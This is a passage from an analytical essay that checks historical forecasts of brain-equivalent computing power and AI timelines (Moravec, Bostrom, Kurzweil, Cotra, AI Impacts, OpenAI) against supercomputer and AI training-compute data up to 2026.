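| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 | Fastest supercomputer | 2019 | 2022 |

The predicted dates for supercomputer speeds were all correct to within about three years. The estimates of the brain's computing power were much less certain. Bostrom's two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and the fastest supercomputers took 13 years to go from the lower figure to the higher one.

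Later research didn't narrow the range much. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough for everything the brain does, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%.

Some of the 1998 inputs now look wrong. Carlsmith thinks neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, at least a hundred times less often than Bostrom assumed. Moravec's retina figure is probably too low, because the retina also does things like anticipating motion and adapting to light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times his estimate, though they may use far more computation than necessary.

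### Moravec and the price of a machine

Moravec based his date for AI on when a machine that could match a brain would cost about $1,000, not on when supercomputers would be fast enough. He expected machines to reach that price in the 2020s. He thought the supercomputers of about 2008 would be more than fast enough, but that nobody would use them to develop AI. "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human", he asked, when millions of people were available.

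The hardware arrived roughly on time if one of his instructions counts as one low-precision operation. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card from 2022, peaks at 83 teraflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic and about 165 in 16-bit. The forecast was much too optimistic if measured in general-purpose instructions. A 16-core desktop processor that ran at 5 billion cycles per second and completed four instructions per cycle would manage 3.2×10^11 instructions per second, about 1/300 of the speed he forecast.

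His larger mistake was to expect that AI developers would not get the most expensive machines. The hardware of xAI's Colossus cost about $7 billion, 350 times as much as the asset he thought too valuable to use for AI. Its peak 16-bit speed is about two million times his estimate for the brain.

Moravec had already described why such spending might pay. He expected robot makers to process large training sets on computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the result into many robots. The cost of one training run can then be spread over every copy. He was right that training would be separated from use, but Colossus is about 2,000 times as fast as the factory computer he imagined.

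### What a brain's speed leaves out

Carlsmith similarly notes that hardware able to run an AI system isn't enough to create it, because training requires running the system a great many times.

Training a model can take far more computing than running it, as Llama 3.1 405B shows. By the 2N rule, generating one token takes about 8.1×10^11 operations, so a computer at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 10^14 operations a second, could produce about 120 tokens a second if memory didn't slow it down. Training the model on the same computer would take about 12,000 years, or 12 years at Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17. These training times can't be worked out from a brain estimate alone, because they also depend on the model's size and the amount of training text.

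Bostrom treated software as a separate problem from hardware speed, and guessed that neuroscience might explain the brain's basic learning principles by about 2012. He thought backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well. Developers went on to train the leading models with backpropagation, without waiting for neuroscience to explain how the brain learns.

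The errors in Bostrom's paper came mainly from his expectations about algorithms, and hardly at all from using supercomputer speed. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines as fast as the best supercomputers. That was about right for his lower estimate, since the V100, a chip that cost around $10,000, passed 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic in 2017. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

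### Kurzweil's falling prices

Kurzweil's main forecasts depended on the price of computing. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 operations per second by around 2020, and the software to match a brain to follow about ten years later. At the RTX 4090's launch price, $1,000 bought about 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a hundredth of what he expected. The card reaches only 1.3 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, so by that measure $1,000 bought less than a ten-thousandth of what he expected. Newer cards haven't closed the gap, even with 4-bit arithmetic.

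His date for the Singularity, a profound change in human capability that he expected in 2045, also came from hardware trends. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs his reasoning. He expected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 operations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new hardware would then perform about 10^26 operations per second, as many as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 operations per second, so a year's new hardware would be about a billion times as fast as all human brains together.

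If the stock of AI chips grew to 36 million H100-equivalents over 2026, as estimated earlier, the chips added that year have a combined 8-bit speed of about 4×10^22 FLOP/s. That speed would have to rise about 2,300-fold to reach 10^26 FLOP/s. If it grew 2.6-fold a year, it would get there in about 2035, only slightly later than Kurzweil expected. But nobody knows whether spending can support such growth for eight more years.

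Kurzweil thought the estimate of the brain's computing power hardly mattered, since even a thousandfold error would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. That assumes the price of computing keeps falling very fast. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so speed per dollar grew about 1.3-fold. At that rate, and with constant spending, making up for a thousandfold error would take about 25 years.

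### The brain-emulation roadmap

Speed is a more sensible measure for brain emulation than for AI training, because the software comes from scanning a brain and the computer only has to run it. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated from both supercomputers and ordinary computers. They labelled one set of dates as the years when $1 million would buy enough supercomputing power, but those dates match the speed of Roadrunner, the top supercomputer in 2008, which cost about $100 million.

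Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that supercomputers would become ten times as fast every 3.7 years, or 1.86 times as fast each year. If that growth had continued from Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer in November 2026 would run at almost 10^20 FLOP/s. LineShine actually runs at about 1/45 of that speed. Sandberg and Bostrom had also warned that energy, cooling and space might slow the growth.

The accuracy of their forecast for ordinary computers depends heavily on numerical precision. The forecast implies that in late 2022 a dollar, adjusted for inflation, would buy about 700 million operations per second. For the same dollar, the RTX 4090 provided about 1.2 billion in 64-bit arithmetic and about 74 billion in 32-bit. The forecast was therefore within a factor of two in the format used for LINPACK, but about a hundred times too low in a format that many brain simulations can use. These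 figures slightly overstate what a dollar bought, because they leave out the cost of the rest of the computer.

LINPACK also overstates how fast a supercomputer can simulate a brain. LineShine's LINPACK score is more than twice the 10^18 FLOP/s that the roadmap gives for a model of separate neurons, but the human-scale brain simulation that Dongarra described ran at only about 0.024×10^18 FLOP/s on most of the machine.

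The roadmap concluded overall that emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if a model of neurons' electrical behaviour is detailed enough. That deadline hasn't passed, so the forecast could still prove right. In 2014 Sandberg estimated a range of dates instead of a single one, using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different random inputs.

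### Counting signals instead of operations

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compared the brain with supercomputers on communication instead of arithmetic. A computer's score in TEPS, or "traversed edges per second", is the number of links it follows each second as it searches a large random network. For the brain, AI Impacts multiplied the number of synapses, 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14, by an average of 0.1 to 2 signals a second, which gave 0.18×10^14 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. Sequoia, then the fastest machine on this benchmark, reached 0.23×10^14.

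AI Impacts had good reasons for the choice. The brain uses much of its energy and volume to send signals, and those signals are easier to count than a neuron's arithmetic operations. AI Impacts also warned that, because of custom chips, forecasts based on ordinary computers' arithmetic could predict dates that were too late. AI chips later had much the same effect.

ScienceAlert's *Your brain is still 30 times more powerful than the best supercomputers* used only the highest estimate of the brain's speed. By the lowest estimate, the supercomputer Sequoia was already slightly faster than a brain. The article also concluded that people would be able to out-think robots for some time, which doesn't follow from a measure of how quickly a machine moves information.

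In 2015, AI Impacts expected the cost of matching the human brain's TEPS (traversed edges per second) to fall below $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029. It assumed that the price of TEPS would fall tenfold every four years, or about 400-fold by late 2025. In November 2025, a cluster of 8,192 H100s set a record of 4.1×10^14 TEPS. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, its price per TEPS was only four to nine times lower than the 2015 price. Matching even the lowest estimate for the brain would cost at least $500 an hour on that cluster, though a smaller one might be cheaper per TEPS.

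The forecast has done badly so far, mostly because the price trend it assumed has not held. This is weak evidence about AI, because language models improved greatly over the same ten years even though TEPS did not become cheap.

### Six years at three growth rates

Forecasters can also go wrong by using growth in supercomputer speed to predict growth in AI training. The speed of the top LINPACK machine grew by about 1.45 times a year from Summit in June 2019 to LineShine in November 2026. Pilz and colleagues put growth in the largest training runs at 4 to 5 times a year, and the table uses 4.2.

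| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the top LINPACK machine | 1.45 times | 9-fold |
| 16-bit peak of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times | 240-fold |
| Total FLOP in the largest training runs | 4.2 times | 5,500-fold |

A forecaster who assumed that training compute would grow as fast as LINPACK speed would underestimate it by a factor of about 600 after six years. This comparison is approximate because the growth rates cover different periods: 2019 to 2026 for LINPACK, 2019 to early 2025 for AI supercomputers, and 2010 onward for training runs.

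Investment explains the gap between the LINPACK leader and the AI supercomputers. According to Pilz and colleagues, the number of chips in leading AI machines and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, or 47-fold over six years. If spending had stayed constant, AI supercomputers would have become only about five times as fast over that period, a smaller gain than the LINPACK leader's. Companies' leading machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for those in the public sector.

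The choice between 64-bit and 16-bit precision made surprisingly little difference to measured growth in this period. When El Capitan first took the lead in 2024, it was about 12 times as fast as Summit on LINPACK, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, and its 16-bit peak is about 13 times Summit's. The difference is likely to be larger in future comparisons, now that chips like the B300 lack most of their predecessors' 64-bit speed.

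Training compute outgrew machine speed by a further factor of about 22 because developers also used the machines differently. In 2019 the largest machines mostly did scientific work, so AI developers had room to use a larger share of them. A run that lasts three times as long, on four times as large a share of the machine and at twice the utilisation, takes 24 times as much compute. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic increases the total further. Developers can't repeat most of these gains, since a run can't use more than the whole machine and few companies want to wait years for a model. Unless they combine more sites, growth in training compute should eventually fall towards the growth in machine speed.

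The 2.5-fold annual growth rate is a trend across 57 machines that ranked among the ten fastest when they began operating. The performance of the leading machine grew more slowly, by about 57-fold from Summit to Colossus in March 2025, or twofold a year, because Summit was unusually fast for its time.

A footnote in the paper appears to misprint Summit's 16-bit speed as 3.5×10^19 FLOP/s. Summit had 27,648 V100s with a peak of 125 teraflop/s each, so the correct figure is 3.5×10^18. The footnote's figure would make Colossus less than six times as fast as Summit, while the main text gives a ratio of more than 50. A forecaster who copied the footnote would conclude that AI supercomputers had grown more slowly than the LINPACK leader.

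Events since March 2025 have supported the AI trend. If computing speed grew 2.5-fold a year from Colossus, the leading machine would reach 9×10^20 FLOP/s in November 2026. Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, has a 16-bit peak of about 11×10^20 FLOP/s. The top LINPACK speed rose only 26% over the same period. Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to 2030, which gave a leading machine that would use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. They thought power was the most likely obstacle.

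### Forecasts based on training compute

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) added up the operations used to train each of about 15 well-known AI systems, which avoided the problem of converting speed into work. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold in total. They made no long-term forecast, but argued that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop.

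Growth in training compute slowed almost at once. The largest system in OpenAI's data, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero of October 2017, took about 1.6×10^23 FLOP to train. The trend implied that the largest system would take more than 500 times as much by mid-2020, but OpenAI's GPT-3 took only about twice as much. Extended to July 2025, the trend gives about 3×10^31 FLOP, more than 50,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

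The trend ended mainly because of cost, as critics had predicted. In 2018 Ryan Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and that even very large budgets could sustain this for only 3.5 to 10 years. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that, if the trend had continued, a single training run would cost more than US annual GDP by 2026. Amodei and Hernandez measured the right quantity, but over a period when developers were starting from very small budgets.

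Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, separated the factors that *AI and Compute* had combined. She estimated how much training compute it might take to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then separately forecast the price of computing, developers' spending and algorithmic progress.

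She used the brain estimates for a different purpose. Her "lifetime" anchor was 10^24 FLOP, which is what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10^41 FLOP. For other anchors, she used the brain's speed to guess the size of a suitable neural network, then estimated how much training it would need. Her combined median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

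Her hardware forecast was very good. She assumed that a dollar would buy about 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this would double every two and a half years, reaching 4×10^17 in 2025. With $1 billion spent on the largest run, that comes to 4×10^26 FLOP, close to the 5×10^26 estimated for Grok 4. At Llama 3.1's speed per H100 and the rental prices used above, a dollar bought 5 to 10×10^17 FLOP, and Grok 4's training would have cost about $0.5 billion to $1 billion. Computing was therefore slightly cheaper than she expected, and spending was about the same or slightly lower.

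Cotra's main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, a gain of 4 to 8 times over six years. The low-end estimate of actual progress is threefold a year, which would compound to more than 700-fold over the same period. She moved her median forecast to 2040 in a 2022 update, partly because she had come to think that a narrower set of abilities, such as automating AI research, would be enough.

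Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 to any use of biology to forecast AI. He argued that the computation a brain or evolution uses is very weak evidence of how much an artificial method will need, because the artificial method may use computation in a completely different way. As a warning, he described Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as a failed forecast of AI by about 2010. Other readers thought he had misread the book, because they took Moravec's expected range to be roughly 2010 to 2030. They pointed out that Moravec had predicted a personal computer as powerful as a brain for about 2028.

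Yudkowsky's broader objection is strong, because when an estimate runs from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, the date depends mostly on how much weight the forecaster gives each anchor. But Cotra's report is much easier to correct because it separates the factors. Someone who disagrees with her on algorithms can change that one number and keep the forecasts of price and spending. When a forecast that extends a single line is wrong, readers can't tell from it which assumption failed.

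### National rankings

Counting TOP500 machines led to mistakes about countries as well. In 2019 the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, compared AI in China, the European Union and the United States, using the number of TOP500 systems as one of its hardware indicators. China led on that indicator, with 219 systems to 116 for the United States. The think tank also used many other indicators and put the United States ahead overall.

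A count of machines gives the 500th the same weight as the first. It also depends on whether owners submit their machines, and many of the Chinese entries were similar, moderately sized clusters at internet and telecoms companies. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, which weights machines by their AI speed, the United States had about 75% of the total in March 2025 and China 15%. Some of the difference between these shares and the count may reflect changes after 2019, so the 2025 figures don't prove that the count was that far off in 2019.

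Adding up LINPACK speeds gives faster systems more weight, but the totals still depend on which owners submit results. LineShine alone accounts for 11% of the combined speed of the November 2026 list, so China's share jumped when LineShine's owner submitted its result. That 11% is close to China's share of AI chips only by coincidence, since China had much the same AI chips in May 2026, when LineShine was not yet on the list.

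In 2026, the experts in The Express Tribune's report on LineShine rightly stressed self-sufficiency, since China had built an exascale machine without foreign GPUs. The Chinese outlet 新智元, however, linked LineShine's first place to AI by putting the ranking and DeepSeek's model in the same headline, although LineShine had only run the finished model. Comparing large AI sites, such as Horinger and Colossus 2, gives a much better measure of Chinese and American AI capacity.

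Even good data on where machines are doesn't show who uses them. Pilz and colleagues point out that many of the systems can be used remotely through cloud services, so a company in one country can train models on chips in another.

### Why forecasters used supercomputer data

For a long time forecasters had little besides supercomputer speed to use, because nobody kept a systematic public record of AI machines. When Pilz and colleagues compiled one, they found 225 systems from before 2019 but considered that data too limited to include in their trends.

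It also used to be easy to convert a chip's speed at one precision into its speed at another. Nvidia's P100, from 2016, peaked at 5.3 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 10.6 in 32-bit and 21.2 in 16-bit, doubling each time the number of bits halved. Even after matrix units arrived, the ratio between 64-bit and 16-bit speeds stayed steady enough until about 2023 that a forecaster who knew which chips a machine used could estimate its 16-bit peak from its 64-bit peak fairly accurately.

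In 2019 and 2022, the top LINPACK machine was also the best AI machine, so forecasters could reasonably use it to estimate the best hardware available for AI, but not to estimate the growth of training runs.

Data that measured AI more directly could produce worse forecasts than supercomputer rankings when there was too little of it. By 2018 the TOP500 list had been through 51 editions, while Amodei and Hernandez had data on about 15 AI systems. Extending the recent LINPACK trend by seven years would have overestimated the top machine's speed by a small factor, whereas extending Amodei and Hernandez's trend would have overestimated the largest training run by a factor of more than 50,000.
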